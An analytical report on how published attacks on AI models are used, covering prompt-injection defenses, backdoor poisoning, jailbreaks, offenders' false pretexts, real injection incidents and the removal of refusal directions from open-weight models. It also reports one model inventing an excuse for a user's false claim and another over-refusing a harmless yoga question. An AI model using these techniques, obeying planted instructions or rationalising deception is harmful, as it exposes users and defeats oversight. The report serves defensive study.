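Programmers were demonstrating prompt injection by September 2022, and Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect kind in February 2023. The first defenses that trained models to treat text in documents as information and ignore any instructions in it appeared about a year later. StruQ and MetaSecAlign both use this approach, and both failed in the retest.

OpenAI now uses a method closer to Madry's. An automated attacker called GPT-Red searches for new injections during training, so the model learns to resist more than a fixed list. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when attacks were generated during training. In OpenAI's internal test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23 percent of indirect injections, and Astra resisted 99.79 percent. If each attempt had an independent chance of working, an attacker would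 need about 18 tries against GPT-5.6 Sol for an even chance of at least one success, and about 330 against Astra.

Real attackers choose their attempts more carefully. A separate test used 1,810 selected attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions. An attacker who could make 15 attempts at a scenario succeeded in an estimated 8.5 percent of cases, down from 27 percent. The improvement is large, but a company whose assistant reads thousands of emails from strangers could still expect some attacks to succeed.

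Other researchers assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and limit what the model can do when that happens. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Suppose a club secretary asks an assistant to email the minutes of the last meeting to the treasurer. One language model, which sees only this request, writes a short program that finds the minutes, looks up the treasurer's address and sends the email. A different model reads the documents and picks out the address, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before each action. One rule might be that minutes can only go to club members.

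If someone hides an instruction in the minutes to forward them to a stranger, the model that reads the minutes can't add a step to the program. An attacker could still get a false address for the treasurer into the data, but the rule about members would block the email. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing the attack, so an attacker can't defeat it with better wording.

The design has drawbacks. In a standard test of AI agents, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected system. Someone has to write the rules, and users who must approve too many exceptions may start approving everything. Tasks are also harder when the next step depends on a document's contents. And CaMeL can't stop false content, so a summary of a poisoned report could still be misleading.

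Commercial agents tend to use looser limits. OpenAI instructs its agents to ask the user before consequential actions such as purchases. In tests of workplace tasks designed to cause mistakes, this reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8 percent to 8.0 percent. But the model can fail to follow this instruction, whereas CaMeL uses separate software to enforce its rules.

### Three quick repairs

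Some attacks led to a fix within months, usually because they depended on one product's settings or one weak step in a procedure.

In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found an odd prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and reproduce text from its training data. They extracted more than 10,000 passages for about $200. They reported the problem to OpenAI in August and published 90 days later, and OpenAI blocked the prompt. The team stressed that the block stopped one way of exploiting the weakness but didn't fix it, since the model still had the passages memorized.

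The same year, Carlini and another team showed that someone could poison the huge collections of pictures used to train AI models. These collections are often lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses were on expired domains that anyone could buy. By spending $60 on these domains, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of either of two popular collections. The team suggested publishing a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for every picture, so that users could reject any file that had changed. Some maintainers did this.

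A hash doesn't help if the collection contained poisoned data from the start. That risk now looks more serious. In October 2025, AISI said its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. In that study, about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes.

The third case was the theft of model parameters. In March 2024 Carlini and colleagues reported recovering the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using only the service OpenAI sold to customers. That layer is a small part of a model. They had told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google restricted the detailed numerical outputs that made the attack cheap. This was the cleanest fix of the three, because few customers needed those outputs in that form.

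### False security, or few protections

The record supports two different judgments. The first is that attack papers exposed false security. Without the work of Athalye's and Tramèr's teams, or the 2025 retest, companies might have relied on defenses that a determined attacker could beat nearly every time. Nasr and colleagues make this argument for their own paper, writing that "not publishing these results would be more dangerous." The argument is convincing for publishing the failure rates but weaker for printing examples of successful attack prompts, as they did, because defenders learn most of what matters from the rates.

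The other judgment is that years of attacks have produced few general protections. In a 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts, the researcher Javier Rando agrees that AI systems are getting harder to break in practice, but he credits most of this to companies surrounding their models with components that outsiders can't inspect. He thinks resistance to the strongest attacks is still unsolved, and that patches for particular jailbreaks leave the underlying weakness in place.

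Both judgments are largely right, because attack papers improved testing a great deal but did much less to produce defenses. The defenses that lasted (adversarial training, randomized smoothing and CaMeL) were all designed on the assumption that the attacker knows how they work. Researchers adopted that assumption because defenses designed without it kept failing, and some of the people who broke those defenses, including Carlini and Tramèr, also worked on CaMeL.

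The best-protected chatbots are weaker evidence that publishing attacks helps defenders. Anthropic improved its classifiers because paid testers and its own staff broke them and reported their findings to the company. AISI works with developers in a similar way. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. These testers took many of their methods from published research, but the attacks that led directly to repairs were mostly private.

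Narrow flaws took months to fix, and the researchers could withhold their findings until then. General defenses took about one to five years, far longer than anyone could reasonably delay a paper.

| Attack | Defense | Delay | How well it held | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples (2013) | Adversarial training (2017) | 3½ years | Survived later attacks; best models got about 75% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures right in 2024 | Mostly research on images; a related method trains GPT-6 Astra |
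| Adversarial examples (2013) | Randomized smoothing (2019) | 5 years | Proven, but only for very small changes | Mostly research |
| Jailbreaks (2022) | More refusal training | Continuous | Weak alone; better in recent models | Most major chatbots |
| Jailbreaks (2022) | Classifiers around the model (2025) | About 2 years | Experts need hours where minutes were once enough | Best-protected hosted models |
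| Prompt injection (2022) | Training against injections (2024) | About 1½ years | Early versions failed; Astra fell in 8.5% of cases within 15 attempts | Some hosted agents |
| Prompt injection (2022) | Limits on what the agent can do, as in CaMeL (2025) | 2½ years | Blocks forbidden actions by design, but not false content | CaMeL was a research design; products use looser limits |
| Extraction of training data (2023) | Block on the published prompt | Months | Stopped that prompt; the memorized text remained | ChatGPT |
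| Poisoning of web datasets (2023) | Hashes for each file | Months | Detects later changes, but not poison present from the start | Some public datasets |
| Theft of model parameters (2024) | Fewer details in the service's output | Months, before publication | Made the known attack much more expensive | OpenAI and Google services |

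## Do criminals and states use published attacks on AI?

People who misuse hosted AI models rarely seem to need a research paper. In the cases companies have described, most lied about who they were, split the work into harmless-looking pieces or used someone else's account. They do use other published material, especially exploit code for ordinary software. Since 2025, people outside research have also started using prompt injection.

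### Attackers who don't compute gradients

The claim that real attackers ignore the research predates most ChatGPT jailbreaks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Giovanni Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson and colleagues from universities and companies compared the academic literature with what attackers did to working systems. Many of the academic attacks relied on the gradient. In one of the team's real cases, the phishing pages that fooled a commercial detector used crude tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. The team could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

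*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about programs that look for intruders on a network. Attackers usually can't see such a detector's parameters or send it queries, and making simple changes blindly is much easier. But the paper takes its claim about real attackers from work by Apruzzese and colleagues, not from a new search for such attackers.

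Surveys of practitioners are consistent with this but don't prove it. In 2020 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organizations, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine learning systems. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a survey of 271 practitioners, found that researchers often assume attackers have information they would rarely get in practice. Neither survey is good evidence of how often attacks happen, because an organization without the tools to notice an attack won't report one.

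Lists of "real-world" attacks can make malicious use look more common than it is. MITRE, an American nonprofit, keeps ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases from ATLAS and pointed out that academics had staged some of them, without malice, against real products. It was unclear who else would want to carry out those attacks.

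An attacker can search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested the program Gmail uses to identify file types. With a search based on GCG, the researchers got malware past it 90 percent of the time by changing 13 bytes. They also considered an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best one, which takes more attempts but no knowledge of the model.

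Attackers now do something similar outside laboratories. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, which the company links to Russian espionage, that used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. When the products had, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. This is an automated adaptive attack on a detector. The agents worked without waiting for a programmer, but the method need not have come from a paper, since malware writers were testing their work against antivirus programs long before they had AI.

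### Where jailbreaks come from

Researchers have mostly learned about jailbreaks in ordinary language from users. Xinyue Shen, Zeyuan Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 of these jailbreaks from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. The earliest appeared about seven months before GCG. They found 28 accounts that had kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days. Five of the prompts worked about 95 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of those five had been online for more than 240 days.

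People on forums evidently invented these attacks without researchers' help. The study may have helped some readers find the most effective ones, since it tested and ranked prompts that had been scattered across many sites. It also gave developers a large collection to train against.

Criminals soon built businesses on such prompts. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an earlier study of 212 "Mallas", which are malicious applications built on language models. The Mallas wrote phishing emails, made phishing websites and generated exploit code, using eight underlying models. Some used uncensored models and others jailbroke commercial ones. The study recovered 182 jailbreak prompts, which proves that the services used them but not where the services got them.

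Sellers don't always disclose what their services run on. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that Xanthorox, an underground service, relied on jailbroken commercial models. A customer of such a service doesn't need to understand jailbreaks, or even know that the service uses one. If a seller adopted a method from a paper, the method could therefore reach many people who would never have read the paper.

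The security company Bitsight also found jailbreak prompts from 2023 still circulating, including one advertised on a criminal forum. These may no longer work. In January 2025 Google's threat analysts reported that offenders had tried publicly available jailbreak prompts on its Gemini models without success.

### What offenders tell the models

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI identified five groups, linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, that were using OpenAI's models. The companies had not seen them do anything particularly novel. In October 2025 OpenAI similarly judged that offenders were adding AI to methods they already used, and were gaining speed rather than new abilities. When one Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests failed, the developer asked for components that looked harmless separately.

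By then, a simple lie could work better than a copied jailbreak. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were posing as security researchers or as students in capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems. One attacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer they had already compromised, and Gemini refused. The attacker then claimed to be playing in a contest and got useful help. Google saw the same person use this story for several weeks, including for phishing, and disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

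Anthropic's cases from 2025 are similar. An extortionist gave Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a file that falsely described the work as authorized security testing. In a larger operation that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, the operators claimed to work for a legitimate security firm. They also split the intrusion into small tasks and gave them to Claude without revealing their real purpose.

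The best evidence comes from logs on the offenders' own computers. AI coding programs such as Claude Code and Cursor record what a user types, and some offenders left these logs exposed online. Cisco Talos' *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026) analyzed a large collection of them. Unlike a developer's report, this research didn't depend on the developer noticing the misuse.

Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that offenders often just claimed to own the system they wanted to attack, or said they were taking part in a contest or a program that pays people to report flaws. Others spread a project over several sessions, or wrote general permission into files that the model would read later. One group of offenders built a platform around neutral wording, so that its agents received requests that sounded innocent. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks.

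Two of the cases show why such weak stories worked. In one, a user with little programming knowledge asked for a program to test a home network's resistance to floods of traffic. The model had already written a basic working version when it became clear that the user was controlling other devices, apparently nearly 2,000 Android televisions. It then objected repeatedly, but the user had the program. In the other case, a model warned the operator of a bulk-mail business that his plan was close to phishing. He replied that the addresses belonged to former users of his own site. The model accepted this and invented an explanation for the evidence against his claim.

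Both models could judge the requests reasonably well, but they couldn't check facts about the person making them. GCG exploits a different weakness, so better training against strange strings of text wouldn't have helped.

Many offenders also hide behind other people's accounts. In a case made public in 2025, Microsoft took legal action against a group it calls Storm-2139, which had used stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and resold the access. In the cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, criminals used one company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some people in the Talos logs also seemed to be using stolen business accounts. Other offenders open accounts in bulk. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described tools that register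 accounts automatically and combine many of them, so banning one account has little effect. These methods solve the problems of cost and identity, but they don't remove the model's safeguards.

Neither Google's May report nor the Talos account of evasion traces a method to an academic paper. Google does use a research term, "jailbreaks", for its offenders' invented expert identities, and researchers have published papers on giving a model a persona and on dividing up harmful tasks. But these similarities don't show that the offenders copied the research. The security company Sysdig suggests, from its own data, that different operators came up with the contest story independently because it works. The story is also an obvious lie to choose, since a real contestant would make the same request.

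The two companies seem to disagree about how well safeguards work. Google saw no "breakthrough capabilities to bypass the core security logic of frontier models" in early 2026, while Talos concluded that safeguards gave little protection. They can both be right, because offenders can pose as legitimate users without breaking the security logic, and they mostly asked for programming help that honest customers need too.

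### The published material that offenders do use

Criminals do read published security research when it helps them break into systems. One French-speaking operator in the Talos report had AI gather public research on React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, and expand the public sample code into a system for stealing passwords and keys. Talos doubted that the operator could do original research on flaws. According to Anthropic, another criminal appeared to collect reports from bug-bounty programs while attacking particular companies.

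AI can also make old disclosures useful to attackers again. Google found attackers experimenting with a plugin for Claude that drew on more than 85,000 cases from WooYun, a Chinese site where people reported flaws between 2010 and 2016. Few people would read that archive, but a model can use it as a guide to where programmers tend to make mistakes. Any harm would come from the collection as a whole rather than from individual reports.

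Publicly available AI hacking programs are spreading the way older attack tools did. Miessler's *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026) tracks 154 of them, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes intruders using some. These programs use AI to attack ordinary systems, not AI systems.

Model extraction is the main exception among attacks on hosted models. Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated it in 2016. Ten years later, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. Commercial rivals therefore appear to have used, on a very large scale, an attack that researchers described first. But training one model on another's answers is standard engineering that any company able to use the answers would already know, so the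 attack papers probably gave these companies almost nothing they didn't already have.

Research has had a more direct influence on downloaded models, where people remove refusals by a method based on a published finding.

### Prompt injection leaves the laboratory

For prompt injection, dates show the order of events more clearly. The table gives the time elapsed since February 2023, when Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection.

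| Reported use outside research demonstrations | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in academic manuscripts, asking AI reviewers for praise | July 2025 | 2 years 5 months |
| Unauthorized release of the coding agent Cline, after a researcher published an injection attack on its bug-report assistant | February 2026 | 3 years |
| Websites with hidden text telling AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments | July 2026 | 3 years 5 months |
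| Criminals developing tools for indirect injection | August 2026 | 3 years 6 months |
| Alibaba Cloud's injections against agents it suspected of abuse | December 2026 | 3 years 10 months |

The dates are those of the reports or incidents, and someone may have tried each method earlier. The first row involves academics rather than criminals. The newspaper Nikkei found the instructions in 17 manuscripts by people at 14 institutions, who presumably hoped that reviewers would give the manuscripts to a chatbot.

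Attackers next tried to get money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites, found by the security company Zscaler, with hidden instructions to pay someone. These pages are evidence of attempts, but they don't show how many agents obeyed. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported on tools for such attacks. The last row is unusual because the injections came from a large technology company. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company called this a measure against abuse and said it would stop.

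The idea is easy to understand, but criminals had little reason to use it for the first two or three years. In 2023, they could steal little by misleading a chatbot that could only summarize a page. That changed when agents gained access to email, code and payments. Defenders therefore had a warning from the papers well before the main danger arrived, but the failure of the early defenses shows that they didn't make full use of it.

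The Cline attack came much sooner after publication. The security researcher Adnan Khan published his findings on February 9, 2026, after private reports had gone unanswered. Cline quickly removed the vulnerable assistant but left a publishing key valid. On February 17 someone used a key to release a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, and people downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. The attacker may have obtained the key before Khan published, so the eight days between publication and attack aren't a reliable measure of publication's effect. But they are close to the six days that botnets took to start using sample exploit code for a network product. Attackers can use details about a specific vulnerable product immediately, but they may not find worthwhile targets for a general idea until years later.

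Criminals sometimes attack AI agents without injecting instructions. In April 2025 the company Invariant Labs published a demonstration showing that someone could hide instructions in the description of a tool that an agent uses. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised*, by rawveg, uses this demonstration as an early warning about agents. That September, security researchers found a malicious email tool for AI agents that used an ordinary line of code to secretly send its maker a copy of every email. The people who installed the tool had already given it access to their email, so its maker didn't need to deceive a model.

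Meanwhile, researchers have kept finding new injections at a good pace. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that broke AI agents in ten days in July 2026.

### Why the papers seem to get so little use

The simplest explanation is that offenders have an easier method. An attack like GCG takes computing power, some skill and, in its usual form, a downloaded model to practice on. Falsely claiming to own a server takes one sentence. The model also keeps working normally through a long programming project after such a claim, whereas some elaborate jailbreaks make its answers worse. The Talos logs directly support this explanation, because they show people trying the easier method and getting what they wanted.

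Google's November 2026 report suggests the same about hacking in general. *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* (Mancini, The Hill, 2026) quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst of the Google group, as saying the attacks do not rely on "groundbreaking methods." They exploit unfixed flaws faster and on a larger scale.

It is harder to rule out that skilled people use research methods without being noticed. A developer can only describe misuse that it has found. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) describes a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The sample is large but includes only people Anthropic caught, and a larger one would have the same fault. Anthropic also warns that the cases in its September report are its most notable and novel, not typical misuse. If anything, that selection should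 make unusual jailbreaks more likely to appear in the report.

The Talos logs avoid the first problem, but they come from people careless enough to leave their records exposed. Both kinds of evidence therefore miss careful people, who are probably more likely to use advanced methods.

Public databases have the same gaps. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) had listed 289 reported attacks by mid-November, including 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. It found reports from two or more independent publishers for only 57 of the attacks, and in 170 cases nobody had named the AI model involved. According to the site, its counts cover only attacks that people noticed and wrote up.

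Companies also have reasons to leave things out of these reports. A developer that found an effective new jailbreak in its logs would be unwise to describe it before fixing it, and would gain little from directing criminals to a useful paper. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also benefit when readers believe that their safeguards stop serious attacks, while Cisco, which sells security products, benefits when readers believe the opposite. So the absence of academic papers from these reports is only moderate evidence that criminals don't use such papers.

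But some attacks are harder to use undetected than others. GCG's suffixes look like nonsense, and a developer could easily notice thousands of requests ending in them. If undetected use is common, it probably involves attacks written in readable language, which look much like the pretexts offenders already use.

The third explanation is that companies fixed the flaws behind published attacks before anyone could exploit them. This has happened. After the test of Gmail's file identifier, Google deployed an improved version, against which even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20 percent of the time. In 2025 the security company Aim found that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a company's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim published the details, and said no customer had been affected.

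But the main reason offenders haven't adopted published attacks is probably that they have easier methods, and repairs explain some of the rest. If repairs were the main reason, offenders' logs should contain many published attacks that failed. Google's January 2025 report mentions some, but Talos saw no sophisticated attempts, not even failed ones. Repairs also can't explain why false identities, which people on forums were using in 2022, still worked in 2026. We don't know how much use goes undetected, but developers could reduce that uncertainty by publishing figures on failed attempts, sorted by method.

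### If the easy lies stop working

The explanation that offenders choose easy methods describes only their present choices, and better safeguards will change how much effort each method takes. If developers start to verify who owns a system before helping to attack it, the most common pretext in the Talos logs will stop working, and a published jailbreak that nobody wanted in 2025 could become attractive.

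So far, offenders seem more inclined to switch models than to use published attacks. One person in the Talos logs gave up on a model that refused and moved to an uncensored one, which complied. Anthropic found malicious hacking on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger protections against it. This would be expected if offenders choose models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's evidence is thin, however, because its report covers cases up to August 2026 and Fable had only been available since June, with an interruption.

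Cost alone won't keep determined groups from using research methods. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costs more than $14,000, which would deter a bored teenager, but not a criminal group that extorts airlines, and certainly not an intelligence service. Their decision depends on how much better the protected model is than one they can download or trick with a simple lie. The difference matters very little for writing a phishing email, but could matter a great deal for finding new flaws in well-defended software.

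Stolen accounts could delay the change. If a developer relaxes its safeguards for security professionals whose identity it has checked, anyone who steals one of their accounts also gets the relaxed version and doesn't need a jailbreak. Developers would have to monitor what those customers do as well as check who they are.

Not every offender would have to learn the research, because the Malla services already sell access to jailbroken models. The person who runs one needs only one working method at a time. A seller who loses customers whenever a developer blocks a prompt has more reason than those customers to read the papers, and earns enough to pay someone who understands them.

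## What happens when the attacked model cannot be patched?

If a hosted model refuses a request, the user can switch to an uncensored model, as one person in the Talos logs did. Many makers of uncensored models use a method from a 2024 paper on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Their use of this method is the best-documented case of outsiders adopting an attack on AI from published research.

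### The refusal finding

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. A model turns each request into a pattern of internal activity, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In every model, a single direction in this space controlled much of the refusal behavior. Suppressing activity along that direction made the models answer harmful requests they normally refused, while increasing it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

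Interpretability researchers valued the result because it tied refusal, a complicated behavior, to a simple internal feature and showed by experiment that changing the feature changed the behavior. The pattern held in models that different companies had trained in different ways. The result also helped explain GCG. In a small model, an adversarial suffix weakened the refusal feature and shifted the attention of some of the model's components from the harmful request to the suffix, though the test covered only one model and one suffix.

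The team also showed that editing a model's parameters made the change permanent, which cost less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. The older way to remove refusals was further training, or fine-tuning. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that used it to remove most of the protections from a model of the same size for under $200.

Removing refusals did little measurable damage to the models. In the largest model from each of five families, scores on a general knowledge test never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, fell in all five, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects models learn to refuse. Losses of this size would matter little to someone who wants help writing malware.

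Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open-weight models. They didn't think the method substantially changed the risk of releasing such models, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. Other researchers had recently weakened refusals by changing a model's internal activity or disabling parts of it, so somebody else might have found the method fairly soon.

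### From a paper to a one-command tool

A practical guide appeared on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, in the same month as the paper. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, credit the guide's author with popularizing the method. The best record of what followed is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which counts 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies on Hugging Face and GitHub from January 2024 to early March 2026.

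| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Developers were already making uncensored models by fine-tuning |
| June 2024 | The refusal paper and the guide appeared |
| Mid-2024 | People published about 30 new applications a month that used uncensored models |
| Mid-2025 | Growth in applications began to speed up |
| November 2025 | A one-command tool came into use, and people made 132 models with it |
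| Late 2025 | New applications reached 140 to 188 a month |
| November 2025 to March 2026 | People published about 338 original uncensored models a month, up from about 89 before the tool |

Applying the method took some programming and a working knowledge of how language models are built until the tool reduced it to a single command. In the tool's first month, people used it to make more than half of all new originals, and the number of people or groups who had ever made one rose from about 640 to at least 1,055. People who used the tool made an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tuned models on conversations with the refusals filtered out.

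The tool explains only part of the increase. It accounted for about 54 percent of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period since November, the tool produced roughly 180 models a month and other methods produced about 155, still well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those 155 may also have come from the tool, since 21 percent of the originals carry no sign of how they were made.

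Most people who run a model at home use a compressed copy that fits on an ordinary computer. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies for each original, and three accounts had made about half of them. One of these accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but other people's copies of the same models remain. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified had spread to other sites. Deleting an original therefore achieves little, though pressure on the few most active copiers might slow the spread of new models.

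### Why the counts differ

Three studies have counted uncensored models on Hugging Face, and their totals aren't comparable.

| Study | Data up to | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any, and compressed copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" | 8,608 |
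| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Models published since January 2024 whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards | 3,471 originals, 547 merged models and 8,164 copies |

Compressed copies of models explain much of the difference between the headline figures. Without the 8,647 copies, Lin and colleagues' total falls to 2,951, fewer than the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs counted over a later period. Lin and colleagues also traced how models and data sets were related, so they could identify a model even if its description never mentioned censorship. A keyword search misses such models, and a keyword like "roleplay" can bring in models whose safeguards nobody had removed.

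Including or excluding models that never had safeguards affects download counts the most. Lin and colleagues give an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in all. The ten most popular models account for nearly half of that total, and most of them are general-purpose models released with weak safeguards or none. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads, about as many as one popular ordinary model had at the time. Neither total measures how many people used the models.

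The studies also disagree about what people do with the models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed 25 percent as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. Lin and colleagues classed only 14 of the 229 GitHub applications in their sample, or 6 percent, as malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or stories. Two security professionals made those judgments by hand. 10a Labs relied on one pass by a language model and didn't measure its error rate, so its 25 percent is a rough figure. An application's existence also doesn't show that anyone used it to cause harm.

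More direct evidence of criminal interest comes from underground forums, though there is little of it. Lin and colleagues searched three forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings. About 20 advertised applications, and in the others, experienced users told newcomers which models to use and how to build their own substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. The main uses were erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking.

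### How much of the harm came from the paper?

The jump in production in November 2025 came after the tool was released, 17 months after the paper. The paper may have had an earlier effect, as Sokhansanj found that the number of new uncensored models grew fastest in the second half of 2024, just after it appeared. But several of the increases also followed the release of popular new base models, and Lin and colleagues found that growth had already started in April 2023. By July 2025, they could identify 548 models made by removing the refusal feature, compared with 1,620 made by training or fine-tuning. The older method therefore seems to have remained more common for at least a year after the paper.

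The balance has since changed. The tool produced roughly 800 of the 3,471 originals in the 10a Labs count, and another 17 percent were made with the same technique but with no tool named. Together they are about 40 percent of the originals, and the true share may be higher. Much of today's supply of uncensored models therefore depends on the 2024 finding.

Its share of the harm is probably much smaller, because fine-tuning works about as well. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to a dozen models made by each method. The fine-tuned models refused 22 percent of the requests, and the models with the refusal feature removed refused 32 percent. A criminal needs only one model and doesn't care how its maker removed the refusals. Some models had no refusals to remove. WormGPT, a criminal chatbot, reportedly ran on GPT-J, an early open-weight model that never had safeguards.

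The record of applications also suggests that developers chose models that were easy to install and had little use for hundreds of new ones. Growth in applications sped up in mid-2025, before the tool existed. At about that time, Ollama was becoming an easy way to get uncensored models. Ollama is a program for downloading and running models on one's own computer, and it appears in the instructions for 43 percent of the applications, while only 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of models powers 30 percent of the applications, and its creator was already uncensoring models by fine-tuning in 2023.

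The earlier figure of 4,160 units of harm for an open-weight model was invented, and was based on the attack giving each attacker one more unit a week than the next easiest method. If that method is to use a fine-tuned model that is nearly as good, the advantage might be a twentieth of a unit, and the added harm falls to 208 units. The twentieth is invented too, but the argument holds as long as the two kinds of model are close substitutes, as the tests by Lin and colleagues suggest.

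There is a good argument that this estimate is too low. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best hosted ones, and a method that takes little compute lets someone remove a new model's refusals on the day of its release. Because the tool runs with a single command, it can also be used by the moderately skilled people in the "Goldilocks zone", who could never have fine-tuned a large model. They might not want to publish the result, and the counts would not include models kept private. The most useful missing measurement is how soon a good uncensored version of each powerful model appeared, before and after the method existed. If fine-tuners took a month and the tool takes a day, defenders lose about a month for every new model because of the paper and the tool together.

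The paper's code was public, but the tool made the method easy enough to use that production suddenly increased. Withholding the code might not have delayed the tool by much, because a capable programmer could work out most of the method from the finding itself. This case differs from a jailbreak whose author can describe the weakness without releasing the program that exploits it.

### What researchers built on the finding

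*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) later compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear or impossible requests. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, apparently because they share a common core. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes related work that separated a model's detection of harm from its refusal. A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful internally while answering it. The developer of a hosted model could try to use that signal to detect jailbreaks.

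Developers can also use this kind of research to make models more helpful. Models often refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and researchers have reduced these false refusals by adjusting a related internal feature, without retraining. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed et al., 2026) combines such an adjustment with a defense. It adds a strong decoy signal to the model, so that an attacker who tries to remove the refusal feature removes the decoy instead and leaves refusal intact.

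The first defenses looked promising in their designers' own tests. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained models to spread a refusal over a longer answer. Removing the refusal feature cut ordinary models' refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points, while the newly trained models still refused more than 90 percent of harmful requests. The training only slightly reduced their general knowledge. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, disguised the refusal signal instead. This raised the refusal score after an attack by only 2 points on one model and by 15 on another, which also became less useful.

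Brugere and colleagues at the bank JPMorgan Chase ran the largest comparison of defenses so far. They tested their own defense, INSEP, and six others on eight models against five attacks. INSEP trains a model so that harmful and harmless requests look similar along the refusal direction, which makes that direction hard to find. Other parts of the training keep the model refusing harmful requests. The team scored models from 0 to 1, giving credit for resisting attacks only if a model still gave coherent and direct answers, accepted harmless requests and kept its general knowledge.

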